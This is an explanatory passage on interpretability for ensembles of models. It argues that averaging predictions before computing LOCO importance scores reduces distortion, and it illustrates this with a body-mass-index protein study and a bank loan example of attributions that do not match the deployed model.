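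Paillard and colleagues, who recommend averaging the predictions first, calculate how much this helps for an importance score called LOCO. It trains a second model without the feature and measures how much the prediction error rises across the dataset. Errors in the two models distort the score, and averaging the predictions reduces this distortion. For B models whose predictions have a correlation of ρ with each other, the remaining fraction is

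ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

apart from sampling noise. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, averaging the predictions first therefore leaves 55% of the distortion that averaging the scores would leave. The formula applies to squared error and assumes that any systematic errors in the models with and without the feature cancel out.

The advantage depends on the score. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles a feature's values and measures the rise in error using the same model before and after. Most of the model's own error cancels in the comparison, so the order of averaging makes little difference.

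Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, using ten models. The averaged model explained 62% of the variation, compared with 54% for a typical single model. Its LOCO scores clearly picked out two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When they averaged the ten models' separate scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

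Paillard and colleagues compare the choice to a trial in which either several juries each hear one witness and then pool their verdicts, or one jury hears all the witnesses. They find that the second approach works better. But they use models only to learn which proteins are related to body mass index, whereas someone else may want to know why a particular model rejected a loan application.

| What we average | What the result describes | What averaging can reduce |
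|---|---|---|
| Attributions from several methods for one model | That model | Errors that differ between methods |
| Attributions for several models | Typical behaviour of models trained this way | Differences between training runs |
| Predictions of several models, before explaining them | The averaged model | Differences between training runs, and prediction error |

If a bank uses one model for its decisions, an attribution averaged over 25 retrained versions mostly describes models that never assessed the applicant. It might show income and debt as equally important when the bank's model relied almost entirely on debt. The bank could avoid this mismatch by also using the averaged model for its decisions, so that the more stable explanation describes the model that made them.
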